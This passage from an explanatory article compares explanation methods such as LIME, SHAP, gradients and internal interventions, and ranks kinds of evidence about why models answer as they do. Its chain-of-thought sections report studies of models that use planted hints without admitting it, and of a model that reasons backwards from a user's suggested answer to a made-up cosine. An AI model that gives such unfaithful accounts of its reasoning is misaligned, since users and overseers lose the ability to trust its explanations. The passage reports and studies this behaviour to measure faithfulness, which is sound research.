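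*Playing the network backward* (2026) includes both this test and pixel flipping, a deletion test of how well a method finds the pixels whose removal affects the network. LIME succeeded in 92.6% of pointing games, compared with 78.9% for SmoothGrad and 55.6% for the plain gradient. In pixel flipping, where lower is better, SmoothGrad did best with 6.05, and LIME's 6.37 was slightly worse than the gradient's 6.33.

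### How LIME, SHAP and gradient methods compare

The broadest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark from Klein, Lüth and colleagues in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It evaluates 17 explanation methods with 20 measures, 11 of them intended to measure faithfulness. It uses three kinds of data, each with three data sets and three network designs. The table gives the average rank of some of the methods across the faithfulness measures, where 1 is best.

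| Method | Images (17 methods) | 3D volumes (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Gradient | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

LIME was the worst method on images and the best on point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Klein and colleagues suggest that LIME and Kernel SHAP work better on these smaller inputs. On images and volumes, both methods scored whole patches, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers drew them. Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP both approximate Shapley values but ranked near opposite ends on images, so a general claim that "SHAP" is faithful or unfaithful is too vague to test.

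The methods' ranking also depended on the measure. On images, integrated gradients came first in the deletion test, fifth in insertion and twelfth in ROAD. One attention-based method came first on three faithfulness measures and last on another. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the measures agreed on its rank more closely than random ranks would. On average, the measures did so in fewer than half of the cases. Klein and colleagues also found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, which conflicts with the ROAR results for such averaging methods.

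Averaging over 11 measures makes the ranking less dependent on any one of them, but several remove features and share the same weaknesses. Ranks also do not show how far apart the methods are. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark compares methods without establishing whether even the best is faithful.

Results on tabular data are just as mixed. *Tree-of-Evidence* (2026) compared methods on a model that predicts deaths in hospital, keeping only the five pieces of evidence each method ranked highest. It measured accuracy by AUROC, which here is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC was 0.801 with SHAP's choices and 0.695 with LIME's. The average error in reproducing the full model's output was 0.039 for SHAP and 0.171 for LIME.

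LIME did slightly better than SHAP in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026). Metamorphic testing checks software whose correct output is unknown by testing whether its outputs relate to one another as they should. Spieker and colleagues required, for example, that shifting a high-scoring feature should change the output more than shifting a low-scoring feature by the same amount. They trained 85 models on each of two data sets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality.

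| Result | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of scores with output changes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Top feature failed to change the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Ratio of the top two scores failed to match the ratio of their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random scores had a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods ranked features better than chance. The ranking was much less reliable for wine, whose 11 chemical measurements are correlated, and the sizes of the scores were unreliable on both data sets. When Spieker and colleagues shifted the features that the methods scored as nearly irrelevant, between 26% and 33% of them still noticeably changed the output or the explanation.

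This test suits LIME better than SHAP. In a linear model, SHAP gives age a score of zero for a patient of average age, although shifting that patient's age would change the output as much as shifting anyone else's. SHAP scores are therefore unsuitable for predicting the effects of shifts, even when they are calculated correctly. The hospital test instead measured which few items preserve the prediction, which may be part of why SHAP did better there.

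Spieker and colleagues also looked at pairs of equally good models whose explanations ranked different features first. Such pairs were uncommon, at 10% to 12% for SHAP and at most 3% for LIME. In most of them, the models' sensitivity did not differ in the way the explanations implied. LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model, and it is unclear whether the models really agreed or LIME failed to show their differences.

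A controlled comparison can also show why a method scores well. Several recent variants of integrated gradients replace the straight line from a black image with a curved path made by an image-generating network. Their developers reported large gains, but the variants changed the starting image, or baseline, as well as the path. Kavak and Wachinger tested the two changes separately on three data sets and two classifiers. When they straightened the paths but kept the endpoints, the results were as good or better. Giving each image a baseline generated for a different image improved the deletion scores in every setting. They then dropped the generator and averaged the results over straight lines from 16 images of random noise. This simpler method ranked first of 15 on seven of nine measures and second on the other two, so the curved paths were unnecessary.

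### Agreement between methods

Researchers sometimes compare explanation methods with one another because they have no correct scores to use as a reference. A catalogue of evaluation techniques from DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes two versions. Some researchers treat SHAP as the reference and measure how closely a new method matches it, while others take agreement among several methods as a sign that all are reliable. The catalogue also cites a warning from Kumar and colleagues that methods may agree because they share biases.

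Methods can also agree because their formulas coincide. For a linear model with the average input as the baseline, SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline are algebraically identical. Their agreement is therefore not evidence of whether the scores suit a particular purpose. With the same baseline data, SHAP and expected gradients would also agree on Bilodeau and colleagues' rising and falling models, but neither would distinguish the two models.

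Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether methods that agree with each other also tend to agree with causal effects. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations of GPT-2 small as a long list of features, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A decoder can turn the list back into activations, so researchers can change one feature and then run the rest of the model.

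Xie and Al-Moubayed ran GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews and used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 7. They trained two probes, small models that predict from the features at the last token whether a sentence is positive. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and the other, a neural network with one hidden layer, was right 74% of the time. The main tests used 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences.

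They applied SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient times the difference from the baseline to each probe, and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. They also steered GPT-2 by adding an amount to one feature at the last token, and measured how this changed the model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". They compared the result with a run in which the autoencoder reconstructed the activations without the edit, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of the edit.

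For the neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings had correlations with one another of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the measured effects were much lower:

| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe's own weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
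| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times difference | 0.20 | −0.03 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. A correlation of 0.28 means that the ranking by score accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking by effect. But when Xie and Al-Moubayed tested ten random samples of 20 features instead of all 116, none of the correlations remained significant after the correction.

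For the linear probe, the averaging itself probably explains the lack of a match in direction. A feature's average score there equals

weight × (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in the 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference in brackets would be zero apart from chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and averages 0.50 in the 2,000 sentences. If its background average is 0.52, the score is −0.04, and if it is 0.48, the score is +0.04. The sign therefore depends largely on which 100 sentences the researchers drew. The probe's own weight does not depend on that draw, and it matched the direction at 0.41.

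Scores for individual sentences also avoid the problem, and Xie and Al-Moubayed tested these by ablation on 100 sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, SHAP's individual scores correlated only weakly with the direction of the effect, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. The averaged scores did worse on the same features, at −0.31 and −0.44. But the averaged scores correlated better with the size of the effect than the individual ones did, at 0.37 against 0.08 for the neural network.

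The scores explain a probe, whereas the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. A feature may help a probe recognise positive reviews even if GPT-2 doesn't use it when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful". SHAP could then describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to learn about the language model. The weak correlations are a good reason not to assume that the features important to a probe also affect GPT-2's output, but they are poor evidence about whether SHAP is faithful to the model it is applied to. The results also show that methods can agree closely with one another while all predicting poorly the effects that the researcher cares about.

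In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences in ways that had a known expected effect. They added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from other sentences, with 100 pairs of each kind. They checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. SHAP's AUROC was 0.79 for insertions but 0.52 for deletions, barely better than guessing. The deletions did affect the model, since GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of them, compared with 70% of insertions.

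Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect. Word position may also have contributed, because the inserted clause always came at the end of the sentence, next to the token where they read the activations, while the deleted word could be anywhere. Deleting words only from the ends of sentences would help separate the two explanations.

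## Ranking the kinds of evidence, from self-report to causal intervention

A language model's self-report, its SHAP scores, its gradients and an intervention on its internal values can each point to a different reason for the same answer. A simple rule would rank self-reports as the least trustworthy, followed by perturbation scores such as those from LIME and SHAP, then gradients, then internal interventions. After perturbation scores, each method requires more access to the model than the one before it and examines the computation behind the answer more directly.

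Researchers have not agreed on how to rank these kinds of evidence. Lyu and colleagues reviewed more than 110 explanation methods but declined to name the most faithful family. They thought a general verdict would be unfair because methods within a family vary so much, and they noted the lack of an accepted standard for measuring faithfulness.

### Related rankings

In *New faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, Madsen orders explanation methods by how much information they use. The order starts with black-box methods, which only run the model, followed by methods that also use the training data, the gradient or the word embeddings, and then methods that can read every weight. Madsen calls this order only approximate. The amount of information a method uses is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. Guided Backprop, for example, needs access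 to a network's internals, yet its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers.

A second ranking comes from Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), which sorts questions into three levels. The lowest level is association, such as whether patients with a fever tend to get higher sickness scores. The next is intervention, such as what happens to the score if someone changes the fever. The highest is counterfactual, such as what a particular patient with a fever would have scored without it. Anyone who can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but observation alone cannot answer a question about interventions. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) turned these into three levels of interpretability.

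Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the hierarchy to research on the internals of language models. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains the relevant information, but the model may not use it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal on the prompts tested, but other mechanisms may also produce refusals. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings, since a verb such as "encodes" can suggest either a correlation or a cause.

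The four steps occupy only two of Pearl's levels. SHAP sets the values of inputs, a gradient gives the effect of a vanishingly small change to an input, and a patch sets an internal value. All three involve interventions, so they belong on the same level. The self-report belongs on a lower one because the investigator only observes it.

The top level is also easier to reach in a network than in medicine. An analyst can rerun a network on exactly the same input with one component changed, but nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without the fever. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for a single change to a network whose output involves no randomness. They also argue that the analyst must specify what stays fixed, and this objection is harder to answer. If a backup component takes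 over when the analyst removes another, whether the removed one was "necessary" depends on whether the analyst lets the backup respond.

### What would change the evidence

One can also compare kinds of evidence by asking how the model would have to differ for the evidence to come out differently.

| Evidence | If the outputs on other inputs were different | If the model reached the same outputs by another route |
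|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Might stay the same | Might stay the same |
| LIME and SHAP scores | Usually change, but can stay the same | Stay the same, apart from sampling noise |
| Input gradient | Changes only if outputs very close to the input differ | Stays the same |
| Internal intervention | Changes only if the experiment uses those inputs | Can change |

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that two models can have the same SHAP score for a feature even when they respond to it in opposite ways.

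The evidence should also help predict the result of an untried intervention. This test applies to all four kinds of evidence, since a sentence, a score and a circuit can each imply what will happen if someone changes part of the input or the model. The test is also hard to pass by luck if the prediction is specific enough.

### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 fails this test. Anthropic's researchers instead traced two parallel paths. One put the sum near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5.

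The two accounts imply different results from interfering with the ones digits. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carried 1, which comes from the ones. In the traced mechanism, the rough estimate does not depend on the ones path. When the researchers suppressed the internal feature for "ends in 6", the rest of the ones path shut down too, but the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact.

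The researchers needed to see the intervention's internal effects as well as the output, because the output alone did not show how the model was adding. The last digit of its new answer, 98, matches the sum of 9 and 9, but a pupil who misread 36 as 39 and carried the 1 would also get 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, which fits neither account well, because 6 and 6 would give a final 2.

They attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to add by whatever method training finds that gives correct sums, but it learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written. A model that did carry the 1 would probably have given the same explanation, so the explanation provides little evidence of which method this model used.

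### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude gave that explanation after it had answered. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought can be part of the computation, because each new token depends on the text so far.

Anthropic's researchers traced examples of both useful and misleading chains of thought. In the useful one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed it finding the square root of 64. In the misleading one, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply the result by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude could not calculate this cosine directly, so it worked backwards from the suggestion, in effect dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8.

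The researchers then changed the suggested answers. Claude's reasoning about the cosine consistently ended at the new suggestion, but Claude still found the correct square root in the other problem. Anyone who can edit the prompt could use this check to detect the suggestion's influence without access to the model's internals.

Many studies of chains of thought use planted hints in a similar way. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises the early history. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that text favouring one answer could shift a model's choice without being mentioned in its reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length also often fail to mention a hint they have used. In some cases, a model even states that it sees no hint and then gives the hinted answer.

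*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. These models produce two texts, the reasoning and the answer shown to the user. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint favoured. Neither text acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of those cases (about 1,240). The answer text did not acknowledge it in more than half of the 10,506 cases.

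The type of hint made a large difference. When the hint was a professor's opinion, both the reasoning and the answer acknowledged it in 58.8% of cases. For the types that Young calls "consistency" and "unethical", the reasoning alone acknowledged the hint in 72.2% and 62.7% of cases, respectively. Models also varied widely, with the reasoning and the answer diverging in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash but only 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, so a single figure for "reasoning models" would describe few of them.

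A model may mention the professor's opinion without saying that it determined the answer, and it may do so just as often when the hint has no effect. To interpret the acknowledgment rates as measures of faithfulness, we would need to know how often each model mentions a hint that has no effect and how often it chooses the same wrong answer without a hint.

Grading adds more uncertainty. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet grader judged 69.7% of responses faithful, while a grader that combined keyword patterns with a second language model judged 82.6% faithful. The gap was 43 percentage points for hints that invite the model to agree with someone. *Lie to Me* concludes that models are less open about such social pressure than about hints that involve breaking rules, whereas Young found that models acknowledged the professor's opinion more openly than any other hint. The two papers may disagree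 because of how responses were graded, given the large gap between graders.

### Influence without a mention

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint the model was given. The paper compares the model's reasoning with and without the hint and finds that the hint often changes the argument. In one example, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. In another, it skips options it would otherwise have considered, such as glaciers and grasslands, and moves straight to the hinted answer.

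The paper also separates a hint's indirect effect, which passes through the written reasoning, from its direct effect, which does not. The usual way to do this is to combine prompts and chains of thought from different runs. Suppose a model chooses the hinted answer with these probabilities:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 70% |
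| Prompt with the hint | 25% | 80% |

Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original reasoning raises the probability by 15 points, which is the direct effect. Leaving the hint out but inserting the reasoning it produced raises it by 60 points, which is the indirect effect. The total effect is 70 points, 5 less than the sum of the two, because the prompt and the reasoning interact, as the fever and the cough do.

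In this example, most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning, which shows that reasoning can contribute to the answer even when it does not mention the hint. But a person who reads a single chain of thought cannot tell that a hint produced it. The argument about the electrical path looks odd only when compared with the version written without the hint, and getting that version requires perturbing the prompt.

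### Reports that depend on internal states

Some self-reports depend on the model's internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by planting internal states with known content. Lindsey obtained a pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording a model's activations when a user asked about dust and subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the concept correctly, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

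Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

These figures make a positive report far more informative than the absence of one. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. If half of all trials contained an injection, a report of one would raise its probability from 50% to at least 87%, while no report would lower it only to about 44%.

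The result also depends on the question. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the planted concept.

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) objects that an injection may simply make a model more likely to say yes. In Lindsey's control for this, injecting the same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions that it would normally answer with no. The objection is therefore stronger against experiments without such a control, especially if the model does not have to name the concept.

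Other researchers have found similar abilities. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. They attribute the ability largely to the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts, including "volcano", which was not among its training examples.

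None of these rates measures how often a model correctly explains why it gave an answer. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing this. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the "bread" pattern into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional.

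Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and also grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state were different. The claim about "bread" was grounded because it depended on the injected pattern, but it was inaccurate because Lindsey had written the word. A self-report can therefore reflect an internal state and still be wrong about what caused the output. Lindsey also found that introspective failures "remain the norm", and that even successful replies may include invented details about what the injected thought felt like.

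### Self-reports against perturbation scores

LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from the model's actual outputs, so the scores cannot simply repeat what people usually say about similar problems, as a self-report can. This is a good reason to rank them above self-reports when nobody has checked either.

A self-report can contain more information, however. Suppose a language model has learned the sickness score and explains, "I add 5 for each symptom and take off 8 if the patient has both." The SHAP scores of +1 and +1 omit the −8. Running the model on all four kinds of patient would check the arithmetic, and an internal intervention could test whether the model subtracts. If the explanation passed both tests, it would be more useful than the SHAP scores for predicting what the model will do, but the reason to believe it would be the tests, not the model's having said it.

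An investigator can likewise use the reasoning of a model that has taken a hint. If the reasoning mentions a professor's opinion, the investigator can remove that opinion from the prompt and run the model again. Even an unreliable self-report can suggest a good experiment.

### Perturbation scores against gradients

Ranking gradients above perturbation scores is the hardest step to defend, because LIME and SHAP already intervene on the inputs. A gradient describes the same kind of intervention with a much smaller change.

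The plain gradient avoids errors from sampling noise and from the choice of kernel width or baseline. It is the better guide to how a tiny change in a continuous feature affects the model's output, but where the output is flat, it misses features that SHAP can detect.

Gradients do not consistently outperform LIME and SHAP in experiments. In Klein and colleagues' benchmark, the plain gradient ranked above LIME and Kernel SHAP on images but below both on point clouds. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests, gradient-based scores predicted the effects of interventions on GPT-2 small no better than SHAP did. It makes more sense to treat perturbation scores and gradients as the same general kind of evidence and choose between them by the size and type of change being studied. If the investigator already has a particular change in mind, running the model on the changed input is better than using either.

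### What internal interventions add

Internal interventions provide information that no method based only on inputs and outputs can. For example, switching off the AND unit distinguished the subtracting network from the sorting network. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but bringing a magnet close reveals the difference.

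A successful patch still supports a narrower claim than researchers often make. According to Joshi and colleagues, it shows that changing a component is enough to shift the output on average over the prompts tested. It does not show that the model needs that component or that no other component could have the same effect. They recommend testing in both directions, by restoring the component's normal value in a disrupted run and disrupting it in a normal run. This helps show whether the model needs the component, although a backup component can still hide the effect.

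A badly chosen patch can be worse evidence than a simple query. It may activate a pathway that stays dormant on normal inputs. A flexible search may also find a variable that the model doesn't need, such as the carried 1 that Sutter and colleagues' recoding appeared to control in Llama 3.1. Claude, a different model, reported carrying a 1, but researchers did not find this step in its traced computation. In both cases, the initial evidence suggested that the model added the way people do, and only a further intervention cast doubt on it.

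Therefore, only interventions that have passed such checks belong at the top of the ranking. An investigator who has run one patch on a few prompts may know less about a model's general behaviour than someone who has queried it on thousands of ordinary inputs.

### Ranking answers to a particular question

Pearl's hierarchy sorts questions by the information needed to answer them. Sorting questions this way works better here than ranking methods, because the best evidence depends on what the investigator wants to know. The table applies this approach to the patient with both symptoms, and its fourth row covers the subtracting and sorting networks.

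| Question | Best evidence | Evidence that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What will the output be if the fever comes down completely? | Running the model without the fever, which gives 5 | SHAP's +1 |
| How does the output respond to a slight fall in a fever measured on a continuous scale? | The gradient | SHAP's +1 |
| How do the 2 points divide if the order of adding the symptoms must not matter? | SHAP's +1 and +1 | The two gradients, which sum to −6 |
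| Does the network subtract points for having both symptoms? | Switching off the AND unit | Any score for the inputs |
| What reason will a nurse get if she asks the model? | The model's self-report | A correct account of the mechanism, which the model may not repeat |

Finally, a hospital that plans to show its staff a model's explanations needs to know what the staff will read, even if the explanations turn out to be wrong.

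The four-step order works best for questions about mechanism. A self-report is a hypothesis about the mechanism, while scores and gradients can rule out some mechanisms that would respond differently to the inputs. Only an internal intervention can distinguish mechanisms that would give the same outputs. The order is a poor guide for questions about inputs, because a few direct queries to the model often answer them better than any of the four methods.

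It also matters whether the question is about answers in general or one particular answer. In the earlier example, the model chose the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 10% without it, so the hint raised the rate by 70 points. A direct query is the best way to measure this overall effect. Out of every 80 hinted answers, at most 10 would have appeared anyway, so the hint was responsible for at least 87.5% of them, but we can't tell from these percentages which ones.

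An investigator could rerun the model with the same random numbers but without the hint, although the result may depend on how the software uses those numbers to choose tokens. The model's reasoning might also help. If the reasoning in one run includes a statement that the model is following the professor, and such statements are rare when the hint has no effect, that run's answer is more likely than the others to have come from the hint.
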